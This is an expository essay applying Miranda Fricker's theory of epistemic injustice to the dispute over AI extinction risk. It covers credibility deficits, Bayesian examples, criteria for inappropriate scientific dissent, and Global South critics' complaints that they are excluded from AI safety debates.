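# Epistemic injustice claims in the dispute over AI catastrophe risk

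## What is epistemic injustice, and why is it alleged in the dispute over AI catastrophe?

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco released a statement in which leading experts said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war (Lajoie and Sridhar, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*). A writer for The New Times in Rwanda argued in *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate* that people must first confront how AI already influences who gets seen, heard or served. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society complained that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what anyone can say in mainstream computer science publications (quoted in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*).

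The dispute over AI catastrophe is partly about whose word counts. Philosophers use the term epistemic injustice for a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower, meaning a person who finds things out, makes sense of them and tells others. The British philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the idea its standard form in a 2007 book, but the complaint is much older. McWilliams's *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice* traces it to Black American women such as Sojourner Truth, who observed in 1867 that men would not hear a woman speak against a man, and to later writers on colonialism, who argued that colonial powers stayed in power partly by leaving the colonised without a voice.

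### Catastrophe assessments as testimony

A catastrophe assessment is a judgement of how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or harm on a comparable scale, and how urgent that danger is. A judgement that the chance is near zero also counts. Some people give a number, such as a 5% chance within the century. Others sign public statements like that of 2023, which ranks the danger alongside others without giving a number. AI companies write risk reports about their own models, and international panels of scientists review the evidence for governments.

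Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, took "global priorities" to mean the most important and urgent problems facing humanity. On that reading, a person could accept that extinction is possible and still refuse to sign the statement because they thought other problems were more urgent.

Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency, and few people can check the technical arguments themselves. Most people who form a view therefore rely on testimony, which is one person telling others what they know, in speech or writing. As McWilliams explains, hearers decide how much credibility to give testimony by judging whether the speaker is sincere and competent on the subject. With strangers, they rely on generalisations about kinds of people (doctors know about illness, salesmen exaggerate), which is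 fine when the generalisation is sound.

Pettigrew (2023) gives a numerical example in *What is the characteristic wrong of testimonial injustice?* Cal, a visitor to Glasgow, thinks the station is equally likely to be to his left or to his right. Elspeth, who lives there, tells him it is to the right. Given his evidence about how often locals get directions right, he should now be 85% confident, and he would be if a man had told him. But he believes women are worse at directions than his evidence shows, so he is only 70% confident. The 15-point shortfall is a credibility deficit. Cal still thinks Elspeth is probably right, so a deficit need not amount to disbelief. It can also occur when the hearer thinks highly of the speaker's reliability. In a variant, Cal sees from Elspeth's badge that she is a mountaineer, which should make him 99% confident, but his prejudice keeps him at 90%.

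Pettigrew also distinguishes between reasons a hearer might give a speaker less credibility. The hearer may suspect the speaker of lying, or may accept that the speaker is honest but doubt their methods, their skill in using them, or their access to relevant evidence. His example of the last is a person who underrates what a foreigner knows because of a prejudiced belief about internet access in the foreigner's country. The same could plausibly happen to an African researcher speaking about advanced AI.

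A credibility deficit is much harder to demonstrate in the AI dispute than in the Glasgow story, where Pettigrew can stipulate that the right answer is 85%. No one can stipulate how much a stranger should change their estimate after hearing an expert put the chance of extinction at 10%.

### Testimonial injustice

"Testimonial Injustice", the first chapter of Fricker's (2007) book, begins with a scene from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf, and she has good grounds, having found Dickie's rings in Ripley's possession. Dickie's father brushes her off: "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He may mean it kindly, since he can see that she is under strain. In the 1950s, when the story is set, he may also have no idea that he is using a stereotype about women to silence her, but he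 still believes her less than she deserves.

The other central example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, Tom Robinson, a young Black man, stands trial for the rape of a white woman, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been useless since a childhood accident. Under questioning, Robinson says he did odd jobs for Ewell because he felt sorry for her. The white jurors find a Black man's pity for a white woman intolerable, lose whatever trust they had in him, and convict him. Fricker insists that the jurors really do fail to believe him, because prejudice has distorted their judgement, and that they do not privately think him innocent.

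Greenleaf doubts Sherwood's competence and the jury doubts Robinson's honesty, as McGlynn points out in *Epistemic Injustice*, a survey of the field. Fricker classes both as testimonial injustice: a speaker receives a credibility deficit because of prejudice in the hearer. (Prejudice can also inflate belief in a speaker, a credibility excess, which she mostly leaves outside the definition.)

On Fricker's account, testimonial injustice requires prejudice. Fricker imagines a moral philosopher who looks up an acquaintance online, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a doctor. He is in fact an ethicist who works in a medical department. When he criticises a theory in her field, she gives his opinion little weight. He gets less credibility than he deserves, but he suffers no testimonial injustice because her mistake does not come from prejudice against people like him. The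 same would be true if she had merely been careless in her search.

A mistaken generalisation becomes a prejudice when the person who holds it resists contrary evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* retells a case that Fricker borrows from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in a remote village believing that women are poor at abstract thought, and nothing he meets there contradicts him. His belief is false but not yet irrational. It becomes a prejudice when he goes to university, studies beside able women and still believes it. The test is therefore how a hearer responds to contrary evidence, which outsiders can sometimes observe.

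Fricker also distinguishes systematic from incidental testimonial injustice. Tom Robinson faces racial prejudice at work, in court and in every other part of his life, so the injustice he suffers as a witness is part of a wider pattern, which makes it systematic. Systematic cases usually stem from identity prejudice, which is directed at people of a social kind such as a race or a sex. Her examples of incidental injustice are a journal whose referees have a dogmatic dislike of a certain research method and mark down anyone who uses it, and a conference where scientists regard the few philosophers present as out of touch and discount whatever they say. The injustice in these cases is confined to the journal or the conference, but Fricker adds that incidental injustice can still ruin a life if it keeps happening to someone in the work that matters most to them.

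These two minor examples resemble the quarrels among AI researchers far more than the Alabama courtroom does. McGlynn notes that many later writers have overlooked them and treated identity prejudice as part of the definition, although Fricker requires it only for her central case. On that narrow reading, a computer scientist whom colleagues despise for belonging to a particular school of thought could hardly complain of testimonial injustice, though the complaint is at least possible on Fricker's own wording. Some philosophers extend the term to prejudice against what a person says, regardless of who says it.

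### Never being asked

In an interview about her work, Fricker described a more extreme case, in which prejudice leads people to overlook someone as a source on a subject, so that the person never gets the chance to contribute. She calls this pre-emptive testimonial injustice.

Failing to consult people leaves very little trace. Greenleaf's put-down can be quoted, but a committee that lists AI risks without consulting anyone in Nairobi has not dismissed any particular person. An investigator has to work from the list of people the committee did consult. Absence from that list isn't enough to show this kind of injustice, because prejudice has to be the reason for it. If nobody in a country had the money or training to take part, the fault may lie in how the world distributes research capacity, which philosophers treat separately as distributive epistemic injustice.

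The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that social structures can deprive people of credibility even when no individual hearer is at fault. McWilliams reports that Fricker accepted that structural cases may exist but held that they must all be pre-emptive, because once a person speaks there is a hearer who responds well or badly. Critics who blame institutions without naming an individual are usually making the kind of charge Anderson described.

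### Hermeneutical injustice

Fricker's other kind of epistemic injustice concerns understanding. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, who worked in a nuclear physics department at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor repeatedly groped her and made advances. The strain made her ill, and she resigned after asking unsuccessfully for a transfer. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to state why she had left. According to *Hermeneutical Injustice* (Falbo 2022), Wood could not find words for what had happened, wrote "personal reasons", and lost her claim. The phrase "sexual harassment" did not yet exist. A group of women, including the lawyers working on her appeal, coined it at a meeting soon afterwards.

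Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make an important experience understood, as Wood could not, because their group has had too little part in shaping the concepts that everyone shares. Romdenh-Romluc (2017), in *Hermeneutical injustice and the problem of authority*, explains that journalists, lawyers, politicians and academics have power over these concepts because they coin terms and write them into laws and workplace rules, and that members of some groups find it much harder than others to enter those professions.

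Fricker separates injustice from bad luck here too. A man with a disease that medicine has not yet identified may miss out on treatment and lose his family's sympathy because his condition has no name. He suffers badly, but Fricker does not consider this an injustice because no one has excluded people like him from medicine.

Other philosophers doubt that Wood was confused. Rebecca Mason, whose argument Romdenh-Romluc summarises, holds that Wood knew the professor had wronged her but struggled to make officials understand it. Fricker's account allows for this, since it covers failures to communicate an experience as well as failures to understand one's own. Mason's point matters for disputes between countries, where a community may have had its own words for a harm for years while the people who write international reports have never learned them.

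### The conditions in brief

A charge of testimonial injustice holds up if

- a hearer gave a speaker less credibility than the evidence of competence and sincerity warranted, or never consulted someone with knowledge to offer;
- prejudice explains this, and an honest mistake or a good reason for doubt does not;
- and, for the systematic kind, the prejudice concerns a social identity and follows the person into other areas of life.

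A charge of hermeneutical injustice holds up if

- the concepts in common use do not allow a person to make some important social experience understood, either to themselves or to others;
- the person suffers harm as a result;
- and the gap exists because the person's group has had too little part in shaping those concepts.

Neither list requires the speaker to be right. McGlynn describes an honest, competent speaker who asserts something false because the evidence happens to be misleading. If racists in the audience dismiss the claim because of the speaker's race, they still wrong the speaker. Romdenh-Romluc argues that Fricker's theory seems to oblige society to adopt a wronged group's account of its own experience, yet there are groups, such as American teenagers who believe they are vampires, whose accounts nobody thinks society should adopt. So someone who warns of extinction may suffer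 an injustice and still be wrong about the risk. An audience may also reject a warning, even mistakenly, without wronging anyone.

### Who makes the charge

Critics in the Global South (the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, taken as a political grouping) say that experts elsewhere decided which dangers count. *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, a 2025 article from the policy institute Research ICT Africa, makes the charge in its title. Liz Orembo, who works there, develops it in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). She objects that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, assumed countries already agree on what safety is when he called in July 2026 for them to align their methods for testing AI and measuring its risks. In practice, she argues, the international agenda increasingly measures one category of risk and overlooks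 others. Part of the critics' complaint is that they were never asked. The part about the meaning of "safety" is closer to Carmita Wood's difficulty.

Sceptics, who hold that the danger of catastrophe is remote, ill-founded or overrated, object to the way their opponents dismiss them. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) gives them some cause. He calls them "deniers" and sorts them into types that include non-experts, people ignorant of the literature, and "wrong experts", meaning accomplished AI researchers who have not studied safety. It is debatable whether this is prejudice. The difference between expertise in building AI and expertise in its dangers may be a good reason to discount a sceptic's view. But the label "denier" gives no reason, and a hearer who accepts it may stop checking whether a particular sceptic has done the reading.

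Warners, who testify that catastrophe is a serious possibility, say that people laugh at them or ignore them. Lazar and colleagues observed in 2023 that the signatories of the extinction statement thought the world was still not taking the risk seriously enough, and the complaint recurred with the public warnings of September 2026. Lajoie and Sridhar open their article by comparing the danger to a familiar Hollywood plot, but they then argue that attention to a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

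Warners also fit Fricker's theory awkwardly because she built it to describe what happens to people with little power, and Lazar and colleagues call the signatories "a powerful group of AI technologists". Her general definition allows a powerful person to suffer a testimonial injustice. But an eminent computer scientist who is treated with contempt for predicting disaster is unlikely to be treated that way at a bank or in court, so the injustice, if there is one, would normally be incidental. A prejudice against Africans as judges of technology would be different, because it could also affect a person's education, visas and career.

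The groups overlap, and one person can have more than one complaint. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a report for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, argues that these countries should be concerned about the most advanced systems. Critics from those countries often regard that concern as somebody else's. The report's lead author, Cecil Abungu, is affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Someone in that position could be ridiculed for warning about AI and neglected as a voice for the Global South, perhaps by the same audience, and it would take some care to tell which prejudice, if either, was the cause.

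## How can a wrongful discount be told from a justified one?

Hearers are often right to discount testimony. Fricker gives the case of Matilda, who has told so many lies that people no longer believe her. They do her no injustice, because her record is a good reason for doubt. Tom Robinson's jury had no such reason to doubt him. Anyone who alleges a wrongful discount therefore has to show that the hearer doubted the speaker more than the good reasons justified, and that prejudice explains the excess.

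### Good reasons for doubt

The most basic reasons for giving a speaker less weight are doubts about honesty and competence. Doubts about honesty need evidence about the particular speaker, such as a habit of telling investors one thing and regulators another. Doubts about competence need to concern the subject under discussion. An engineer who trains language models may know little about labour law, so a labour lawyer can reasonably give the engineer's views on it less weight. The engineer can reasonably do the same with the lawyer's views on how training changes a model's behaviour.

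A conflict of interest is a weaker reason to discount someone's claims than people often assume. Furman's review of *The Fight against Doubt*, a 2018 book by the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, repeats two of the book's examples. Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, who once chaired the UN's climate science panel, had investments in alternative energy. A rule of ignoring everyone with money at stake would have excluded both of these defenders of mainstream science.

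A stake in the conclusion is still a good reason to inspect someone's work. Miller (2021), in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, describes an industry researcher who fed ladybugs genetically modified corn. After eight days almost all of them were dead. In the next experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. A reader who knew who employed the researcher would have had reason to check how long the experiment ran, and it is the early stop that discredits the result. In the AI dispute, an employee with shares in an AI company might play down the danger to avoid regulation, or play it up to make the product sound powerful, so a hearer who knows only about the shares can't tell which way to correct.

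Track record is another good reason to discount some views more than others. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, but many people have made dated forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do, and it is reasonable to put more trust in those who did well. It is uncertain how far that skill carries over to forecasting catastrophe.

Prejudice can be as selective as a reasonable judgement of expertise. The jurors readily believed Tom Robinson when he said he did chores for Mayella Ewell, but not when he said he was innocent. Dembroff and Whitcomb (2019), in *Content-Focused Epistemic Injustice*, use the case to show that prejudiced hearers typically reject some of a speaker's statements while accepting others. If a funder trusts Kenyan researchers on Kenyan labour markets but not on advanced AI, his trust in them on labour doesn't show whether he doubts them on AI because of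 what they have studied or because of a stereotype about what Africans are likely to know.

### What a discount does to belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the loss. It states how far a piece of evidence should move someone who already has an opinion:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the speaker would be to make the report if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a hearer thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI company has concealed a serious accident, which is odds of 1 to 9. An employee then reports that it has, and the likelihood ratio for her report is nine. The odds become 1/9 × 9 = 1, so the hearer should be 50% confident. If prejudice makes the hearer treat the ratio as three, the odds become 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, and confidence rises to only 25%.

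If 100 of 1,000 companies have concealed an accident, employees like this one report 90 of them. They also raise false alarms about 90 of the 900 innocent companies, so 50% of their 180 reports are true. The prejudiced hearer assumes 270 false alarms instead of 90, which would make only 25% of 360 reports true. An inspector who investigates when a report is at least 40% likely to be true would act on the fair estimate but not on the prejudiced one.

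However, a hearer could arrive at 25% without any prejudice. If employees like her did raise 270 false alarms, a ratio of three would be correct. A hearer could also give her the full ratio of nine and reach 25% by starting from a belief of about 3.6% (odds of 1 to 27). *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It* (Lowe, 2024) separates the hearer's estimate of the speaker's reliability from the plausibility of the statement considered apart from who makes it. Prejudice can distort either. So if two people hear the same warning about AI and come away with different levels of belief, the difference does not by itself show that one of them wronged the speaker.

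The rule also explains why repetition adds little. If a second employee investigates independently and makes the same report, with the same ratio of nine, the hearer's belief should rise from 50% to 90%. If he merely repeats what the first employee told him, he would have said it whether or not it was true, so his ratio is one and the hearer's belief should stay at 50%, even after fifty more people repeat the report without checking it. If he checks first, passing on every true report and catching half of the false ones, his ratio is two and the hearer's belief should rise to 67%.

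A listener who gives no extra weight to the fiftieth repetition of a claim therefore does not wrong the speaker. This applies both to signatures on a warning about extinction and to articles that all cite the same essay against such warnings. Miller holds that agreement among researchers is good evidence of knowledge when they mean the same things by their terms and share basic assumptions, their evidence comes from varied methods, and they themselves vary, for instance in sex, politics and employer.

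### Signs of prejudice

Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez (2022), in *Testimonial Injustice: The Facts of the Matter*, doubt that anyone can confidently identify a single act of testimonial injustice. An investigator would have to establish that the hearer gave the speaker too little credibility, that the hearer was prejudiced, and that the prejudice caused the shortfall. They argue that no one can establish any of these in a one-off exchange, but they think an observer can recognise a recurring pattern in how a hearer responds to members of a particular group.

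One contemptuous remark about an African researcher or an AI sceptic is therefore weak evidence, and a hundred reactions to comparable speakers would be much better. Someone who has evidence of that kind can ask:

- Does the hearer give a reason that concerns this speaker and this subject? "She has never worked on the question" is such a reason if it is true. "People like that always exaggerate" is not.
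- Does the hearer apply the same reason to allies? A critic who dismisses one scientist for owning shares in an AI company, and approvingly quotes another who owns the same shares, has some other motive.
- Is the discount in proportion? A conflict of interest might justify cutting a ratio of nine to five. It does not justify ignoring a document that anyone can check.
- Does the discount shrink when the speaker supplies what was missing? Solomon's belief about women became a prejudice when he met able women at university and kept it anyway.
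- If nobody consulted the speaker, did the organisers look for people with the relevant knowledge, and whom did they pass over?

A bad answer to one of these questions doesn't prove prejudice, since people also apply rules unevenly out of haste or party loyalty. But a hearer who does badly on several of the questions, with many speakers of the same kind, needs a good explanation for it.

### Forecasts, experiences and priorities

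The right questions also depend on what kind of claim the speaker is making. "There is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century" is a forecast. "Moderating violent material for an AI company has left me unable to sleep" is a report of the speaker's own experience. "Governments should deal with extinction risk before they deal with working conditions" is a claim about priorities.

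A forecaster needs relevant knowledge and good methods. Suffering harm from today's AI does not make someone better at predicting extinction, and it isn't obvious that building AI does either. The moderator doesn't need such expertise to report how she sleeps, since she is better placed than anyone to know. A hearer who rejects her report needs some reason to think that she is lying or that something else is the cause. But she cannot tell from her own case how many other moderators suffer in the same way, so a hearer may believe her completely and still ask for a survey.

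Claims about priorities depend partly on values, on which scientists have no special authority. Furman recounts the dispute over Plan B, an emergency contraceptive. The US drug regulator declared it safe and effective for females of all ages, but the government kept requiring a prescription for those under seventeen until the courts overturned the policy. People could accept everything the regulator said about safety and still disagree about the age limit.

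People who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe can still disagree about what to fund. Suppose two officials both put the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people at 1%, and they can fund one of two programmes. An AI safety programme would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.999%, which on average saves 80,000 lives (0.00001 × 8 billion). A health programme would certainly save 50,000 people who are ill now. The first official counts every expected life equally and chooses AI safety. The second thinks a government owes more to identifiable people in present need, so he counts each of them double. The health programme then scores 100,000 against 80,000, and he chooses it.

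They could also disagree even if they shared the same values. If the first official came to think the safety programme would achieve only half as much, its benefit would fall to 40,000 expected lives, and she would switch to the health programme while still putting the risk at 1%. So someone who refuses to rank extinction first may still believe the forecast, and a warner who takes the refusal as disbelief may be complaining about the wrong thing.

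Experts can also commit an injustice. De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2022), in *On Masks and Masking*, argue that officials wronged laypeople during the Covid-19 pandemic when they presented lockdowns as following directly from the science. Whether to lock down, and for how long, also depended on how much weight to give civil liberties and economic recovery. By hiding those judgements, officials kept the public from seeing whether different values would have led to a different policy. A panel of AI experts would do something similar if it estimated the risk of extinction and then announced, as though it were part of the same finding, that this risk must come first.

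### Prejudice against what is said

In the 1980s, public health experts warned the Reagan administration that HIV was an alarming threat that needed immediate action. Officials rejected the warning and refused to approve research money that Congress had allocated. They called HIV "the gay disease" and treated support for research as support for gay people. The experts were mostly heterosexual white men in government and science, so prejudice against them probably doesn't explain why officials rejected the warning. They also had the words for what they wanted to say.

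Dembroff and Whitcomb call this content-focused injustice, which a hearer commits by rejecting an assertion at least partly because of a prejudice involving its content. The prejudice may be against the people the assertion is about. The evangelist Billy Graham rejected Alfred Kinsey's 1953 findings on women's sexual behaviour, and Dembroff and Whitcomb think Graham's beliefs about women probably explain why. The prejudice may also be against people the hearer merely associates with the subject, as in the HIV case, where the warning was about a virus. A hearer can also commit the injustice in advance, by preventing himself or others from encountering the information. Officials did this too when they refused the research money.

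Dembroff and Whitcomb hold that the main victims are the people whom the rejected knowledge is about. They argue that the rejection harmed gay men as "things known", because it helped to keep society ignorant of them in ways that denied them equal standing. The usual definition covers only wrongs done to someone as a knower. A single rejection may do little damage, which they illustrate with the philosopher Marilyn Frye's image of a birdcage, where each wire is a minor obstacle and only the whole set confines the bird.

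Removing prejudice against speakers would therefore solve only part of the problem. Lowe imagines a juror at Robinson's trial who no longer believes that Black people lie but keeps his other racist beliefs. Robinson's story, that he helped a white woman out of pity and resisted her advances, would still strike this juror as absurd. Mayella Ewell seems to have understood this. She testified that she had offered Robinson a nickel for the work, and Lowe thinks she did so because the jury would have found unpaid kindness from a Black man too implausible. In terms of Bayes' rule, the juror uses the right likelihood ratio but starts from a prejudiced prior.

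The theory fits some complaints about AI better than others. If an editor dismissed a European academic's findings about Kenyan data workers because he thought such workers always complain, he would meet Dembroff and Whitcomb's conditions, even though he held no prejudice about the academic's identity. An editor who rejected a warning of extinction because it sounded like science fiction is a harder case. The conditions cover only prejudice against groups that suffer structural oppression, and the warning is about everyone. Dembroff and Whitcomb leave open that less systematic kinds of content-focused injustice may exist. Lowe's wording is broader, covering prejudice that distorts the hearer's view of the facts, but his main examples also involve racism and sexism.

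### Too much credibility

Fricker left credibility excess mostly out of her theory because, she argued, being believed too readily does not insult a speaker. The philosopher José Medina replied that deficits and excesses often occur together. The jury could not give Robinson too little credence without giving his accusers too much. David Coady, another philosopher, treats credibility as scarce when a hearer has to choose between two conflicting accounts, since any undeserved belief in one takes belief away from the other. Gonzales Rose, in *A Critical Perspective on Testimonial Injustice*, applies the idea to real criminal trials, where prosecution witnesses may gain credibility from their racial identity, to the detriment of a defendant from a racial minority.

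Dembroff and Whitcomb note that hearers sometimes treat people as authorities on a marginalised group because they are outsiders to it, but stop once those people contradict the prevailing prejudice.

In the AI dispute, a famous executive would receive excess credibility if, for example, his forecast deserved a likelihood ratio of three and audiences gave it nine. From a prior of 10%, they would end at 50% instead of 25%. Whether this wrongs anyone else depends on the circumstances. A reader can believe both that AI might cause extinction and that a company mistreats its data workers, so excess trust in the executive need not take anything from the workers. The workers have a much stronger complaint if a parliamentary committee has room for only six witnesses and invites the executive to speak about working conditions because of his fame.

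### Could any rejected view claim injustice?

If prejudice against ideas counts as epistemic injustice, anyone with an unpopular idea can allege it. Lowe considers a version of this objection, that content prejudice may affect almost every biased judgement, so people would be wronging one another constantly. He accepts that they probably are, in small ways. Giving a statement 60% credence when it deserves 65% is not a serious wrong, and he would focus on systematic and significant cases.

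That reply deals with trivial cases, but some people who allege prejudice are badly wrong about matters of life and death. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, came to distrust mainstream research on AIDS because he suspected the scientists of at least implicit racism. He consulted scientists outside the mainstream, and Furman puts the resulting avoidable deaths at 330,000. Smith (2025), in *A Flock of Dodos and the Battle Against the Zombies*, argues that science deniers who wrongfully downgrade experts' authority commit an epistemic injustice against them. Since scientists and their critics can both allege injustice, the allegation cannot show which side deserves belief.

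Philosophers of science have looked for an independent way to identify dissent that does more harm than good. In 2015, Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed four conditions: rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences if it were true, the dissenting research breaks accepted standards, it protects producers at the public's expense, and the producers and the public are largely different people. Their model case was the tobacco industry's denial that smoking causes cancer. But the conditions about producers miss an obvious case, because denying that HIV causes AIDS harms the companies that make AIDS drugs. Le Bihan and Amadi (2017), in *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, argued that outside agendas and severe consequences are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to be detrimental. They focused instead on whether the science is skewed and effectively spread to the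 public.

Miller proposed three conditions in *Philosophy of Science* in 2021, any one of which is enough to make dissent inappropriate:

- The process that produced the dissent, or turned it into policy, is politically illegitimate, for example because of massive lobbying.
- Accepting the dissent would distribute the risks of error unjustly, for example by making powerless people bear the harm if it turned out to be false.
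- The dissenters use a standard of evidence outside the workable range. Scientists conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. Miller thinks 6% would have served as well, but 45% would let through results barely better than chance. A standard that rules out an unwelcome result in advance fails too, as in the ladybug experiment.

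The standard-of-evidence condition is the easiest to apply to AI. A sceptic who accepts only an actual catastrophe as evidence of danger has set a standard that no warning could meet in time. If someone warning of catastrophe treats every failure of an AI system as a sign of danger and every success as a sign of dangerous power, no evidence could count against the warning.

The condition about risk is harder to use because the sides disagree about what harm an error would do. If the sceptics are mistaken, everyone may die, but if the warners are mistaken, regulators may have neglected surveillance and disinformation, as Lajoie and Sridhar fear. Miller discusses a similar dispute over HIV, where deniers said that the drugs caused the symptoms of AIDS. He proposes adopting the prediction of whichever side is more likely to be relying on knowledge, and the medical consensus passed his tests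 of agreement. No comparable consensus exists on the probability of AI catastrophe. If Orembo is right that countries do not agree on what "safety" is, the requirement of shared meanings is not met.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann doubt that any set of criteria will work. In their 2018 book they examined several tests, including ones based on financial interest, bad faith and credentials, and concluded that each excludes some useful dissent or admits some harmful dissent. They added that even if inappropriate dissent could be identified, banning it and discrediting its authors both have drawbacks. They prefer to make scientific institutions more trustworthy, so that bad dissent persuades fewer people. Miller wrote his conditions partly in answer to their criticisms. Elliott (2024), in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, thinks criteria like Miller's can expose flagrant cases but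 that people will disagree about whether a difficult case meets them.

Elliott's example is Lyme disease. Medical guidelines recommend 10 to 28 days of antibiotics and advise against long courses for patients whose symptoms persist. Some doctors and patients disagree, and leading experts have called their view "antiscientific, baseless and unethical". But some of the trials behind the guidelines found improvements in symptoms such as fatigue. At least some had also enrolled patients who had already taken a lot of antibiotics and so may have been less likely to benefit. How much these weaknesses in the evidence matter, given the serious side effects of long treatment, is partly a value judgement. Elliott recommends making such judgements explicit before deciding whether the dissent is acceptable.

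The objection is right that a broad notion of prejudice against ideas invites abuse, and the literature on dissent offers no mechanical way to prevent it. But rejection alone does not establish an injustice on any of these accounts. The conditions that Dembroff and Whitcomb work out all involve prejudice against an oppressed group. They think content-focused injustice may also occur without prejudice, but their central cases are unjust because each helps keep such a group misunderstood. A believer in a flat earth whose critics have examined and answered the argument can show neither that prejudice nor that effect. Critics also do not wrong a speaker simply by contradicting them in public. Terzian and Corbalán (2021), in *Our Epistemic Duties in Scenarios of Vaccine Mistrust*, argue that people who hear someone deny well-established science generally have a duty to object. They think this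 duty can give way when objecting would do more harm than good, as it sometimes would with people who are merely hesitant about vaccines.

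## What do critics in the Global South say is being ignored?

### The open letter of May 2023

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google and began warning about the dangers of digital intelligence. A CNN interviewer asked him about people who had spoken out earlier, such as Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Hinton said that Gebru's concerns were not as "existential" as his own.

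The following week, sixteen women and non-binary technology experts replied with Coding Rights' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, an open letter to news media and policymakers. They described themselves as people of the "global majority", a term that covers the peoples of the Global South and people of colour elsewhere. They wrote that technology executives and their publicists had long defined what the media treated as a risk, while the signatories' own communities suffered the harm. They said they were kept at the margins of consultations because they talked about "real and present danger and not science fiction". Hinton, by contrast, got heavy coverage, and policymakers and chief executives asked him for guidance. The signatories said that rich white men alone should not decide which threats to society count as existential, and that a refugee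 who loses asylum because of racism in border management already faces an existential threat.

Critics in the Global South asked journalists and policymakers to cover more kinds of harm and to consult a wider pool of experts, including the critics themselves. They considered it more important for journalists and policymakers to seek guidance from the communities that technology harms most.

Most of the sixteen signatories had founded or were running organisations: Rosemary Ajayi (Digital Africa Research Lab), Esra'a Al Shafei (Majal.org), Nighat Dad (Digital Rights Foundation), Gebru (Distributed AI Research Institute), the journalist Arzu Geybulla (Azerbaijan Internet Watch), Jessica González (Free Press), Jac sm Kee (Numun Fund), Libby Liu (Whistleblower Aid), Safiya Noble (Center on Race and Digital Justice), Paola Ricaurte (Tierra Común), Thenmozhi Soundararajan (Equality Labs) and Joana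 Varon (Coding Rights). Noble, Ricaurte and Sasha Costanza-Chock were university professors. The others were the writer Nanjala Nyabola and the digital rights activists Htaike Htaike Aung and Marianne Díaz Hernández. Several signatories worked in the United States, so the letter is partly a complaint from the Global South and partly one from women and people of colour in the American technology world.

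Hinton's remark does not show that he disbelieved Gebru, since he could have accepted all her findings and still judged that losing control of AI would be worse. The different receptions of the two warnings are better evidence for the signatories. Race and sex may explain the difference, but Hinton was also one of the most famous scientists in the field, and a pioneer who turns against his own technology makes news. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to compare how many warnings from people of similar standing were received.

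The signatories complained that nobody asks for their views, that listeners do not believe them, and that listeners rank their concerns below extinction. Other critics make the same complaints, some of which are more common than others.

### Not asked

African writers complain most often that their perspectives are missing. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) wrote that global debates on AI safety had not meaningfully included African perspectives. At a webinar about the paper, which Research ICT Africa reported, Samuel Segun called Africa's perspective "vitally missing" and said this was probably because developers do not necessarily build their models with Africa in mind.

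In The New Times, a state attorney at Rwanda's Ministry of Justice gives two examples of what experts elsewhere might miss. The Kinyarwanda word *gukora* ordinarily means "to work", but during the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi it was also a euphemism for "to kill". An AI system trained without that history could badly misread a witness. The attorney also imagines a West African family that applies for a loan to pay for a funeral. A credit system trained on Western habits might treat the request as irresponsible and refuse it. The attorney asks whether experts include such people when they discuss what "we" must do about AI.

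A similar complaint came from China in July 2026, after more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed an open letter, organised at Stanford University, about economic upheaval rather than extinction. Huang (2026), writing with Frederik Anseel in *The West is debating AI's future with half the world absent*, agreed with every word of the letter but pointed out that four in five signatories came from the United States and Canada and almost all the others from Europe. None came from China, which they say does about half of the world's development of frontier models. They considered the omission unintentional and blamed a gap in what Western observers know. On Fricker's account, such an omission is not a testimonial injustice, because prejudice did not cause it, but it could still be a structural injustice in Anderson's sense.

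Segun and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for Africa's absence that doesn't involve prejudice. Only 26.8% of the African states for which they had measurements showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. Britain, the United States, Japan and several others had founded such institutes after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. If governments with institutes mostly talk to one another, they will leave out countries that cannot afford one, even if they have no prejudice against Africans. But Kenya belonged to the international network of institutes without having its own, according to EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), an account of a seminar at the University of Cape Town. Organisers who wanted African members could therefore admit countries without institutes.

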